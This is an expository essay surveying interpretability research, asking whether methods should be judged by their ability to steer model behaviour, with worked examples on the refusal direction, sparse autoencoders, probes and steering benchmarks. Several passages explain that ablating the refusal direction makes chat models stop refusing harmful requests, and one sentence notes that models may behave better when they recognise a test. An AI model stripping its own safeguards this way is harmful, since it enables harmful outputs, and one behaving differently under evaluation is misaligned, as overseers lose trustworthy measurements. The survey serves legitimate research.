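# Should interpretability methods be graded by their ability to steer behaviour?

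## What interpretability methods claim and what steering does

Interpretability is the effort to understand what an AI model has learned and why it behaves as it does. Researchers today mostly study large language models, which are neural networks that read a text and predict how it continues. Developers choose how to train such a network, but training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine its behaviour, and nobody knows in advance what those weights will do. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that studies the computation inside the network. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) define understanding that computation as being able to use knowledge of it to predict the network's behaviour or to reach some other practical goal, such as more precise control. Under this definition, knowledge that helps people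 control a model can count as understanding even if it doesn't help them predict what the model will do.

Testing a model from the outside takes fewer resources, so the case for looking inside depends on what such tests miss. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that two models can give identical answers on a test through quite different computations, and one may rely on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better during the test. But claims about a model's internals need checking too. One popular check is steering, in which researchers alter what a method found and see whether the output changes as the claim implies. Whether steering should be the main way to grade a method is disputed.

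### Activations, layers and directions

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention component moves information between tokens, and a second component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately. Neither component overwrites the list. Both add to it:

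new h = old h + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) compares it to a shared memory that every layer can read from and write to. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

The list h at one layer, for one token, is an activation. In a real model it holds thousands of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is a line in that space. Researchers work with directions because a single number in the activation often varies with several unrelated concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept corresponds to a direction. If so, the same direction could be used for both reading and writing. Measuring how far an activation extends along it would show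 how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of it would push the model's behaviour towards the concept. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have also found concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting regions of the space.

The example throughout is a direction linked to refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of this training in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. Then they averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other.

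Suppose that activations have only two entries, and that the average activation is (5, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives the unit vector (0.6, 0.8). An activation's component along this direction is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. This gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 for the harmless average and 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 for the harmful average.

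Every layer and token position yields its own difference, so Arditi and colleagues had many candidates. They tested each one on 32 further instructions of each kind and kept the candidate that best produced refusals when added and best suppressed them when removed, with little change to anything else. They had therefore already selected each model's "refusal direction" for steering well before they used steering as evidence. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same averaging technique, with 450 prompts of each kind, but sets the layers by depth.

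### Readings, feature lists and circuits

Averaging is one method among several, and the others deliver different things.

A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property. For refusal, they would train it to distinguish activations from requests the model refused and requests it answered. Given a new activation, the probe computes a weighted sum of its values and converts the sum into a probability. Sawant and Krejčí compare probes to thermometers in the hidden layers, because they show that information is present at some depth but not whether or how the model uses it. High accuracy can also mislead, because a flexible classifier may predict even meaningless labels. Barez and colleagues describe one safeguard, which is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that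 of the first. Even then, the probe may have learned a different property that coincides with refusal in the training data. If all the refused requests concern violence, for example, it may have learned to detect violence instead of refusal.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, delivers a labelled list of features, and it needs no concept to start from. The SAE is a second, smaller network with two halves. An encoder turns the activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and a decoder D rebuilds h from the few entries that remain. In the standard version, training minimises

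‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding the activation. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction in activation space. The features have no labels at first, so people or automated pipelines look at the texts on which each feature is most active and write one, such as "apologies". An SAE result therefore involves two claims, that the features are sensible units for describing the model and that the labels fit them, and either can be wrong. Some features duplicate one another, and in a poorly tuned SAE between a tenth and a half of them may never become active.

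A circuit is a set of connected parts that researchers say does a particular job in a model. The parts may be attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention component), MLPs or SAE features. For example, an induction circuit lets a model continue the sequence A B C A B with C. In a small model, one attention head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C contains information about the B before it. When the second B arrives, another head uses that information to attend to C and makes C more likely as the next token. To check a circuit, researchers disable it and see whether the behaviour fails, then disable everything else and see whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues estimate that a typical circuit explains only 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. Researchers can find a refusal direction without identifying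 the parts of a refusal circuit, which would have to include those that detect harmful content, those that write along the direction and the later ones that respond to it.

### Steering and other ways to change a model's output

Steering changes an activation while the model runs. The usual form is

h ← h + αv

where v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength. Take the harmless activation (2, 1), let v be the difference (3, 4) and set α to 1. The result is (5, 5), the point where the average harmful request sits. The later layers carry on from there as though the model had computed (5, 5) itself. Setting α to 2 gives (8, 9), well beyond either average, and in practice Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, note that a model's output degenerates if the multiple grows too large. Strengths do not carry over between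 models, either. With vectors of length one, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, steered one model at α = 100 and another at α = 2.5.

When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction at a single layer, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B normally lists three health benefits of yoga when asked. With the direction added, it produced a refusal stating that yoga can be dangerous.

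Ablation removes a direction from an activation. The activation (2, 1) has a component of 2 along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8), so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of zero along that direction. Adding a direction tests whether more of it is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. When Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer and token, the models refused far fewer harmful requests.

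In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as a harmful request and a harmless one with similar wording, copies the activation at one place in the model from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. The researcher doesn't have to choose a direction or strength beforehand, so patching is well suited to finding which parts of the model a behaviour depends on.

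Prompting and fine-tuning are more familiar ways to change behaviour, and neither requires examining the model's internals. Prompting changes the text that the model receives, so it works even for people who have no access to the activations. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new examples, which changes its weights and affects every later use. Steering requires access to the running model but no retraining, and its effect ends when the researcher stops adding the vector. Prompting and fine-tuning matter here as baselines, the simpler methods with which a new one should be compared.

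Later experiments found more than one direction that controls refusal. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, which ranged from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals almost equally, for both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The effects of ablation differed more between the sets. Removing the safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the incomplete or unsupported requests. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several independent directions that control refusal.

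It is also unclear what the original direction represents. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal" only to describe what the direction does, and allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing that people have a word for. The yoga reply, with its warning, is compatible with any of these. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence for a distinct harmfulness direction. Steering along that direction can lead a model to treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while steering along the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing the model's assessment of harm.

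### Five criteria for one claim

Whether "this direction represents refusal" is a good finding depends on what one wants from it. Five criteria are in play, and each sets a different test:

- For causal efficacy, adding the direction must make the model refuse requests that it would otherwise answer, and removing it must make the refusals stop.
- For faithfulness, the direction must be part of the computation by which the model arrives at a refusal on ordinary inputs, when nobody is intervening.
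- For predictive power, readings along the direction must forecast which requests the model will refuse among those that nobody has yet tried.
- For understandability, the people who receive the explanation must be able to grasp what "refusal" covers here and reason correctly from it about the model.
- For practical usefulness, the direction must improve the result of some task outside interpretability, such as cutting needless refusals, by more than a simpler method would.

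The 2024 experiments mainly test whether a direction causally affects the model's behaviour. They provide much less evidence about whether the direction's label is right. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into them, because a direction that steers refusal may not be the model's only representation of refusal, or a complete one.

Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on a different set of criteria: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. The last covers both whether an explanation helps people predict a model's behaviour and whether it helps them repair its errors. The list above separates prediction from usefulness because a finding may well provide one without the other.

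### Audits, oversight and the choice of criterion

Much of the demand for interpretability comes from people who have to decide whether a model is safe to use, either in an audit or through oversight. An audit is an investigation of a model, often before release, in which auditors have limited time to work through a set of questions and deliver a judgement. Oversight is the continuing supervision of a model in use, and each check has to take little enough compute to run alongside the model's work. Sharkey and colleagues count both auditing and real-time monitoring among the field's goals.

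An auditor and a supervisor could both use the refusal direction, but in different ways. The auditor might add or remove it to see how the model's behaviour changes, and could spend a day on a surprising result. The supervisor would more likely leave the model unchanged and monitor the reading, with an alarm for requests that look harmful but score low. The auditor's experiment needs a direction that strongly changes the model's behaviour, but success in that experiment does not establish that the reading is right about requests nobody anticipated, which the alarm requires.

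*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field lacks evaluation criteria more than it lacks new methods. It proposes judging a finding by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible outside interpretability research. The choice between grading methods by steering and grading them by one of the other four criteria matters because researchers build towards whatever test they expect to face. In the search for the refusal direction, for example, a candidate that detected refusals perfectly but steered badly would have been rejected. Across a whole field, the same kind of selection determines which methods people develop and which ones an auditor or a supervisor trusts.

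## The argument for causal efficacy

Researchers who grade interpretability methods by steering usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Claims about a model's internals are claims about causes.
2. Correlations between activations and behaviour cannot establish such claims.
3. Interventions, which change the activations and record what happens to the output, can establish them.
4. Control over models is itself a goal of interpretability.
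5. Researchers can measure changes in output and compare them with the changes that methods from outside the field produce.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weak conclusion is that a claim about a mechanism can be true only if what it describes has some causal effect, so a direction that changes nothing under any intervention cannot be part of the mechanism. The strong conclusion is that the better a method steers, the better it is. Only the strong conclusion ranks methods, but the premises support it much less well than they support the weak one.

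### Claims about mechanisms as claims about causes

Interpretability researchers describe their aim in causal terms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field's methods, defines the aim as finding components whose activations are "causally responsible" for particular behaviours. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers who write that a circuit computes a function, or that an attention head mediates a behaviour, are claiming that it has causal influence inside the model.

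Much of this work borrows its account of causation from the philosopher James Woodward, who treats a cause as something that one could in principle manipulate to change its effect. The encyclopedia entry *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the idea with a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so the reading predicts the storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't bring one on. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

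P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

Here "do" means that somebody set the reading independently of the weather instead of observing it. On this account, "a direction causes refusal" means that setting the activation's component along that direction would change the probability of a refusal.

Some claims about internals are not causal. "A classifier can predict refusal from this layer" may be true even if the model never uses the information. But researchers often word such findings more strongly. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable. The premise therefore holds for claims about mechanisms, which much of the literature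 at least appears to make.

However, a causal explanation can still be a poor one. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out in *Causal Abstraction* (2025) that researchers already have every low-level causal fact about a network, because they can list its weights and operations. People can learn almost nothing from that list about why the model behaves as it does.

### What correlation leaves open

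A probe can extract information from a model's activations even if that information plays no causal role in the model's behaviour. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, an observer could work out from the ripples which word the letters spelled, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. Joshi and colleagues describe the same problem for refusal. The activations at one layer may predict refusals accurately only because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both those activations and the refusals.

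Researchers tried to deal with this partly by improving the probes. The check with randomly assigned labels described earlier comes from the control tasks Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. A probe that passes it may still be detecting information that the model does not use. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead erases the information and measures how the model's behaviour changes.

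Millière and Buckner explain one method of erasure, iterative nullspace projection. To test whether a model uses grammatical number, researchers train a linear probe to tell singular nouns from plural ones, then remove from every activation the component that the probe relies on, much as ablation removes the refusal direction. Other directions may carry the same information, so they train a second probe on what is left, remove its component too, and repeat. If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using grammatical number. If its performance doesn't change, the probes were picking up information that the model didn't need, at least in the linear form that such probes can detect.

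Probes could decode the state of the board from the activations of Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner report that when researchers altered the activations to indicate a different board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. In shallow versions of the model, though, the board representation had no such causal role.

The premise about correlation is sound, but it applies only to claims about mechanisms. A probe may be useful for predicting refusals even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects, just as a barometer is useful for forecasting storms it does not cause.

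### What an intervention can establish

Joshi and colleagues use two iron filings, one of them magnetised, to show why interventions reveal more than observation. The filings look and weigh the same, so the only way to tell them apart is to bring a magnet near them. Similarly, two directions may predict refusal equally well even though only one affects it.

But not every change that follows an intervention is good evidence. *Causation and Manipulability* requires that the intervention alone set the supposed cause, and that it not affect the outcome by another route. Drug trials can violate the second condition. Patients who take a pill may recover faster because they expect to, even if the drug does nothing.

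Researchers can measure and set every number in a neural network exactly, as Geiger and colleagues note, which makes these networks seem ideal for clean experiments. But most claims are about concepts, and setting the numbers exactly doesn't guarantee a clean change to a concept. For example, it is unclear whether the refusal direction represents refusal or danger.

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's "causal ladder" to set limits on what steering can show. The ladder separates questions about association, about the effects of interventions, and about what would have happened in one particular case under a different intervention. If adding αv to the activations raises the rate of refusal, researchers have learned that this intervention changes refusals, on average, under the conditions they tested. They have found what Joshi and colleagues call a "control handle". They haven't shown that v is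 the only route to a refusal, or that the model represents refusal along v. Those claims would need further evidence, such as signs that the effect carries over to other kinds of input and is specific to refusal.

A well-known argument from the philosophy of physics has a similar limit. Hacking (1997), in *Experimentation and scientific realism*, holds that the best evidence for unobservable entities comes from experiments in which physicists use them to produce new phenomena and to study other parts of nature. In the standard example, physicists searching for free quarks changed the charge on a small niobium ball by spraying it with electrons or positrons. People who can use electrons to look for something else have good reason to believe that electrons exist. They needn't believe any particular theory of electrons, and the argument doesn't imply that things nobody can manipulate are unreal.

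Applied to language models, this reasoning suggests that reliable steering is evidence that the model responds to something real, even if we have given it the wrong name. The reasoning doesn't support the weak conclusion, that a true claim requires a causal effect. That conclusion comes from Woodward's account of what causes are.

### Control as a goal and output as a common measure

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues give the most explicit defence of grading by intervention in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024, revised 2025). They call intervention a fundamental goal of interpretability and propose judging the correctness and usefulness of methods by how well people can use them to edit a model's behaviour. They argue that researchers often justify interpretability by its promise to make models safer or less biased, but seldom test whether the methods help anyone change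 a model.

Control is surely a goal, but that has no bearing on whether an explanation is true. A drug can cure people even if its makers are wrong about how it works. Joshi and colleagues reply that the explanation still matters in practice, because people who don't know why a method works can't tell when it will stop working. They cite earlier findings that model edits can fail when someone rephrases the prompt, and that the effects of steering vectors can become miscalibrated on unfamiliar inputs.

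The premise about measurement is more about comparing methods. There is no obvious way to score a probe's probabilities against an SAE's labelled features. But once researchers use each method to change a model's text, they can compare the resulting texts with each other and with those produced by prompting. Many of the field's own measures don't allow this comparison. An SAE's reconstruction error, for instance, doesn't show whether the labels are right or whether anyone could use the features for control.

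In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) observes that researchers usually report the result of an intervention as a single number, even when they watched the results come in or directed later tests towards suspected failures. Asiaee proposes stating exactly which inputs and interventions the score averages over, and calculating confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers test in these ways. On circuits in GPT-2 Small and on models of handwritten digits, the procedure confirmed some claims of high fidelity but showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. This is a bigger problem for the strong conclusion than for the weak one, since a ranking depends on differences between methods.

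### How far the premises reach

The weak conclusion follows from Woodward's account of causes and the premise that claims about mechanisms are causal. If the refusal direction is part of the mechanism, then some intervention on it must change the output. The premises about correlation and intervention explain why researchers have to intervene to find that effect. One failed intervention doesn't refute a claim about a mechanism, though, because a component may contribute to the output and still have a substitute. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers can switch off many attention heads in a trained model with little visible effect, apparently because some heads are redundant.

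The strong conclusion also assumes that the size of an effect measures the quality of the finding. Suppose researchers use one method to find a direction and correctly report that it causes a twentieth of a model's refusals. They use another method to find a vector that makes the model refuse everything, and wrongly label it "politeness". The "politeness" vector is much better for steering, but only the claim about the weaker direction is true.

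Joshi and colleagues suggest another reason for doubt: steering may require less precise knowledge than other tasks do. Finding a region of activation space that several related concepts share may be enough to steer a model, but editing a single piece of knowledge requires separating the elements within that region. A method could therefore steer well without distinguishing concepts that the model represents separately.

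The premises about control and measurement rank methods only as tools for control. Prompting belongs in that ranking, and a good prompt may rank first even though it reveals nothing about the model's internals. If it does, the strong conclusion, read literally, would make prompting the best interpretability method. Defenders of that conclusion can reply that they only mean to rank methods that make claims about internals, with prompting as a baseline. This restriction is reasonable, but anyone who adopts it accepts that an interpretability method has to do something besides steer.

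### Predicted effects and desired effects

Part of the disagreement arises because people intervene on models for two purposes. One is to test an explanation, by predicting what should change if the explanation is right and checking whether it does. The other is to get a particular output, by looking for an intervention that produces it.

An edit that makes a model perform worse can still support an explanation of how the model works. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) on BERT, an early language model. BERT had to fill in a verb that agreed with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are heavy". The researchers edited the activation at the missing verb so that it wrongly indicated a position inside the clause, and also made the opposite edit. If BERT uses clause boundaries to find the subject, the first edit should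 cause more agreement errors and the second should cause fewer. More errors after the first edit would therefore support the explanation.

A researcher can also get a desired output without learning how the model works. Geiger and colleagues argue that a successful analysis by activation patching implies some ability to control the model, but that the reverse is not true. If one entry in the activation is 0 for every possible input, setting it to 10 might change the output dramatically. But patching would only replace one 0 with another, so the entry can't explain why the model treats any two inputs differently. Geiger and colleagues still regard this kind of steering as a way to discover how to control a model.

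### Grading methods by intervention in practice

Bhalla and colleagues put the argument into practice by treating several methods as versions of one procedure. Each method encodes an activation x as a list of features z. A researcher edits one feature, and a decoder turns the edited list back into an activation for the model to use:

z = f(x),  z′ = Edit(z),  x̂′ = g(z′)

An SAE already has an encoder and a decoder. The logit lens applies the model's final conversion to an activation from an earlier layer, so each feature is a token and its value is that token's score. The tuned lens does the same after a learned linear transformation. Neither lens has a decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues built one for each by approximately inverting the conversion. They treated a probe as a list with a single feature and edited the activation by adding a multiple of the probe's weights, as with a steering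 vector. For SAEs and lenses, they set the chosen feature to α times the largest value in z, which makes it the dominant feature whenever α is above 1.

The same α can mean a small edit for one method and a huge one for another. To compare them, Bhalla and colleagues measured the size of the edit relative to the activation:

‖x̂′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

In the earlier example, steering moved an activation from (2, 1) to (5, 5). The edit has length 5 and the original activation has length about 2.24, so the ratio of the edit's length to the original's is also about 2.24. In Bhalla and colleagues' examples of successful steering towards "yoga", the ratios range from 0.3 to 0.9.

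They scored the results in two ways. The intervention success rate is the share of outputs in which the intended concept appears, and they use it to test whether an explanation is correct. The coherence-intervention tradeoff is how much text quality suffers for a given success rate, and they use it to test usefulness. A Llama model rated each output for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Human raters also scored 100 outputs from each model without knowing where they came from, and their ratings correlated with the Llama ratings at 0.71 to 0.94.

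The main experiment used ten topics: beauty, chess, coffee, dogs, football, New York, pink, San Francisco, snow and yoga. Bhalla and colleagues wrote 210 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a favourite joke, so that a sensible answer could include any of the topics. An intervention succeeded if the topic's word or phrase appeared in the output. They tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, all small and old by the standards of 2026.

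The two lenses generally had the highest success rates for an edit of a given size, but ReFT-r1, a set of features trained using labels and for intervention, did better in the one model where Bhalla and colleagues could test it. When they required coherence to stay within one point of its normal average, the logit lens succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and the tuned lens about 60 per cent. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits to reach reasonable success rates. The probes were not good at steering towards a topic even though they had classified both their training and test sentences with 100 per cent accuracy.

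No method offered as good a tradeoff as asking the model to talk about the topic. This comparison covers only three of the four models, because GPT-2 Small was not trained to follow instructions. Prompting also generally did best on three harder targets: religious language, gendered language and replies in French.

The lenses' lead over the other methods partly reflects the choice of task. Each logit-lens feature corresponds to a token, and the test was whether a particular word appeared. Bhalla and colleagues chose the topics partly because the lens was certain to have features for them. They also suggest that lenses capture information about the next token, while SAEs and probes tend to capture information about the text the model has already processed. The edits made with lenses and with SAEs were nearly at right angles, even when both succeeded. The lenses' success rates are good evidence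 that their features can make a model produce a word, but much weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses those directions when it produces the word without intervention.

The SAE results show the value of testing predicted effects. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to bad labels. For example, a feature labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to concern beans, so steering with it increased mentions of coffee only some of the time. Steering exposed the bad label, as a test of an explanation should. But the same feature might have scored well under the label "beans", so the low score may reflect the label more than the feature.

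Bhalla and colleagues recommend lenses for accurate explanations but doubt that lenses will steer effectively in real applications, where they consider steering vectors and prompting more promising. They therefore don't give a single ranking of methods. They also report that AxBench, a steering benchmark that another group developed independently, produced results similar to theirs.

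## Measuring steering success

Grading methods by steering requires a way to score a steered model's replies. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a procedure that several later benchmarks have borrowed from. It tests whether steering can compete with prompting and fine-tuning when the target is any concept that can be described in words and the model writes full replies instead of single words.

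### From a steered reply to a score

Wu and colleagues tested two Google chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features with automatically generated labels. For each concept, a separate language model wrote 72 replies that incorporated the concept, and the model under test wrote 72 ordinary replies. These 144 replies were the training data for probes and other methods that learn from examples. The SAEs did not need this training because each concept was already the label of one of their features.

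The steering test then has four steps:

1. The model answers ten everyday instructions while researchers steer it towards the concept, at 14 different strengths.
2. A second language model, acting as judge, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for relevance to the instruction (i) and for fluency (f).
3. Researchers combine the three ratings into their harmonic mean, 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f), and count the result as 0 if any rating is 0.
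4. They use five of the instructions to find the best strength for that concept, and report the average score at that strength on the other five.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of replies scored this way. One model, steered towards alcohol, was asked to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 2 for relevance, so its score is 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. Another model, steered towards China, was asked to suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described the sights of Beijing. It got 2 for the concept, 1 for fluency and 0 for relevance. The harmonic mean of these is 0, although their ordinary average is 1.

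The harmonic mean stops a method from earning a high score by making the model repeat one word. It also makes the scale coarse, because a single reply can score only 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. An average well below 1 therefore implies that many replies scored 0.

### Steering and detection results

AxBench also tests detection, which means telling texts that contain a concept from texts that don't. Some of the test texts use a related word in a different sense, to catch methods that react to the word alone. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Averaged over the four layers, the results were:

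| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept to go before the instruction. LoReFT learns small edits to a model's activations from examples. Wu and colleagues class it as fine-tuning, though some later researchers count it as steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns a single direction for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means is the averaging technique that produced the refusal direction.

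Every reply scores either 0 or at least 1, so the SAE average of 0.165 means that at least five in six replies scored zero. Even prompting must have scored zero on at least a tenth of its replies. Some replies score zero because the steering was too weak to introduce the concept and others because it was strong enough to wreck the reply, and the average doesn't separate the two.

Prompting's lead also depends heavily on the model. On Gemma-2-2B, prompting scored about 0.7, level with LoReFT and not far above ReFT-r1's 0.63 at the earlier layer. On Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored about 1.07, while ReFT-r1's best result was still 0.63. Prompting presumably did better on the larger model because that model was better at following instructions.

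Probes ranked near the top for detection but near the bottom for steering, since the direction that best separates two sets of texts may have little effect on the model's later layers. The detection test is also fairly easy to pass without looking inside the model. A classifier that only counted the words in each text scored 0.914, far above the SAEs.

Wu and colleagues tried to improve the SAEs' results by replacing each concept's labelled feature with whichever feature best classified the training texts. The detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157.

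### Labels and the choice of features

The labels may again partly explain the SAEs' results. Wu and colleagues caution that the automated pipeline that generated them tends to describe features by single words and miss broader patterns. If a feature is mislabelled, as the "coffee" feature was in Bhalla and colleagues' tests, the SAE steers towards the wrong concept, whereas a probe trained on texts about coffee still steers towards the right one.

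Choosing features by classification should have dealt with many bad labels, and the jump in detection suggests that it did, but steering didn't improve. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) offer an explanation in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*: most features that respond to a concept in the input don't produce it in the output.

They give every feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the feature's direction. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they run the model on a neutral phrase ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature strongly, and measure how much more likely the best-placed of the 20 becomes. In samples of 100 features per layer, high input scores appeared mainly in the first half of the model and high output scores in the last third, and few features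 had both.

For example, one feature in an early layer responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A feature for "hair" in a later layer has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength led the model to describe a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Choosing features by how well they classify texts would tend to favour features like the one for "primary" over features like the one for "hair".

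When Arad and colleagues dropped features with output scores below 0.1, the SAEs' AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Filtering therefore multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold improvement they describe is relative to the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported, which their own SAEs already exceeded before filtering. Since each AxBench concept comes from one feature, dropping a feature also seems to drop its concept from the average. If so, the filtered SAEs were scored on an easier set of concepts than the methods they were compared with.

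The output score doesn't settle how to select features either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports better steering in all three models it tests when SAE features are chosen by how much they shift the model's next-token predictions. Researchers usually steer with the top k features on some ranking, but *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that keeping only the top half of such a set and filling the rest at random from nearby ranks sometimes steered better.

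Jørgensen and Hansen changed how features are labelled and selected. They took labels from posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball", instead of asking a language model to describe each feature. They treated each SAE feature as a classifier that predicts a tag when the feature is active on a large enough share of a post's tokens, and looked for the tags it predicted best. They discarded rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

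With these pairs, SAEs in Gemma-2-9B scored about as well on several forums as LoRA had in AxBench. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Wu and colleagues had measured it at about 0.6 on this model, well above difference-in-means but below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen couldn't get the available SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B to steer well with the same approach.

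Several results suggest that AxBench had been grading the labels rather than the steering method itself. Prompting's score also rose with the new labels, perhaps because they were clearer to the model. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed. And when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with the old Neuronpedia labels, they got results similar to the original ones.

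Labels can't be the whole explanation, because Jørgensen and Hansen's selected features still steered better than random features under the old labels. Some features are therefore better for steering regardless of how they are labelled. Removing the output score from the selection made only a modest difference, which suggests that a close match between a feature and a topic is itself a fair guide to what the feature does.

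The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and didn't run LoRA on the new tags. If simpler concepts helped prompting, they would probably have helped LoRA too. The SAEs were also tested on the 50 topics that suited them best, whereas LoRA had to learn whatever concept it was given. The results show that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but not that somebody with a particular concept in mind will find one. AxBench had scored the feature, label and selection rule together, and most of the improvement came from changing the label and selection rule. Both changes relied on labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

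### Side effects and lost capability

AxBench rates only the steered reply, so its score does not measure whether steering harms the model's other abilities. For example, a model steered to write about coffee may do so fluently but have become worse at arithmetic.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured how accuracy and coherence change under Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that turns a request such as "be funny" into a set of changes to SAE features. They asked two Llama models 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, while steering them towards 14 styles. A judge rated how well the answers fitted the style. On the 8-billion-parameter model, Auto Steer scored 3.34 for style and a simple prompt scored 2.98, but accuracy was 46 per cent instead of 66. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the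 style scores were 3.57 and 3.11, and accuracy was 73 per cent instead of 87. Coherence also fell, from 4.6 to 2.2 out of 5 on the smaller model. Accuracy was lower partly because replies with no answer in the required format counted as wrong.

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that simple prompting offers the best balance. But on the larger model the prompt barely changed the style (3.11, against 3.09 with no request), so it may have preserved accuracy partly because it had so little effect. They also used the steering strengths that Auto Steer proposed, and weaker steering might have reduced accuracy less.

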